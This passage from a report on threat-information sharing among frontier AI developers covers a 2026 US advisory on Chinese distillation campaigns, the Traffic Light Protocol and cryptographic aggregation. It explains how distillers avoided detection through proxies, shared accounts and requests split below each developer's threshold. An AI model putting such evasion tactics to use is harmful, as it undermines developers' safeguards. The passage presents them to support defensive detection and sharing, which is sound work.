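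An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for frontier AI would have about half a dozen members, while the one for banks has thousands. A single AI company that withheld information would therefore leave a much larger gap than a single bank does, but the other members would also be more likely to notice and retaliate. The company staff who sit on scoring panels would often be the same people who share information through the ISAC, and they would have the same reasons to withhold it from the panels.

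### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a public warning about *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale of these campaigns and to the use of proxies and shared accounts to get round the developers' restrictions.

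A single owner could see only part of the activity in this case, because the accused companies spread their requests over several developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Suppose each of five developers investigates any customer who sends more than 100,000 suspicious requests a day. An operator who sends 60,000 a day to each of them, 300,000 in all, stays below every developer's limit. The developers would catch the operator if they added up their counts and could tell that the requests came from the same operator.

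According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies told developers to look harder for odd patterns of use, to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share more intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers. But a distiller may log in with a paid account and ask ordinary questions. It isn't certain that the 2015 law treats this as a cyber threat, so the government couldn't promise its usual protection to companies that shared information about it. In March, CNAS had asked Congress to cover indicators of distillation explicitly.

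A public warning reaches small developers that belong to no information-sharing group, and it gives assessors a source to cite when they rate the threat to a deployment. But this one came almost two years after the earliest activity it describes, and the accused companies could read it too. According to the agencies, those companies already test the answers they get for signs of tampering, and they now have reason to test more thoroughly. Developers have to use a more private channel to share details that an operator could change overnight, such as account names or addresses.

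### Sharing without revealing everything

The simplest private route is a marking rule. Security teams around the world use the *Traffic Light Protocol*, in which the sender labels a document with how far it may go:

| Mark | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
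| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The distillation advisory carries the last of these marks, as does WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), a notice to water utilities. The marks are easy to apply and understand, but they rely on recipients to comply. A recipient who leaks a red document breaks a convention and perhaps a contract, and the sender may never find out who leaked it.

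Firms can also remove their names from the reports they share, which works well in a large group but badly among the few frontier developers. If five companies belong and one files an anonymous report, each of the others has only four suspects, and a mention of an unusual chip or a date may narrow these to one. The sharing body can wait and release several reports together, but this delays the warnings.

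*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey that covers 12 studies of threat sharing, describes models in which a trusted third party collects firms' reports, removes identifying details and analyses them together. This intermediary could tell a developer that three others had faced the same attacker without naming them. It would also hold a complete account of every member's weaknesses, so its own security would have to be at least as good as its best-protected member's.

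Cryptography can remove the need to trust anyone with the raw reports. Suppose three developers had 4, 0 and 7 serious intrusions last year and want only the total. Each splits its number into three pieces that look random but add up to the number once everyone drops the hundreds, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others:

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
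|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 61 | 22 | 21 | 04 |
| B's number | 35 | 48 | 17 | 00 |
| C's number | 90 | 9 | 8 | 07 |
| **Sum of pieces** | **186** | **79** | **46** | **11** |

Each developer announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The three sums add up to 311, and the last two digits give the answer, 11. No developer has seen another's number. A related method, *homomorphic encryption*, lets a server add up encrypted numbers that it can't read, and only the holder of the key learns the total.

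If three developers use these methods, A and B can share their numbers, subtract them from the total and learn C's. With only two developers, each can learn the other's number by subtracting its own. The methods also can't detect false reports, so a developer that reports 0 after seven intrusions makes the total wrong without the others knowing. An assessor would still have to check the reported numbers against the logs.

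Developers can use similar techniques to compare lists of suspicious accounts or addresses and learn only which entries they have in common, which would suit the distillation problem. Scrambling each address with a standard one-way function and comparing the results would not keep the lists private. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can scramble them all and look up the matches. Protocols designed for comparing private lists prevent this by mixing in secret keys.

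Counts and lists are easy for rival owners to share. But assessors most want to know why a safeguard failed, and explaining that means describing the building, the team and the mistake involved. No encryption scheme lets rivals learn from such an account without reading it.
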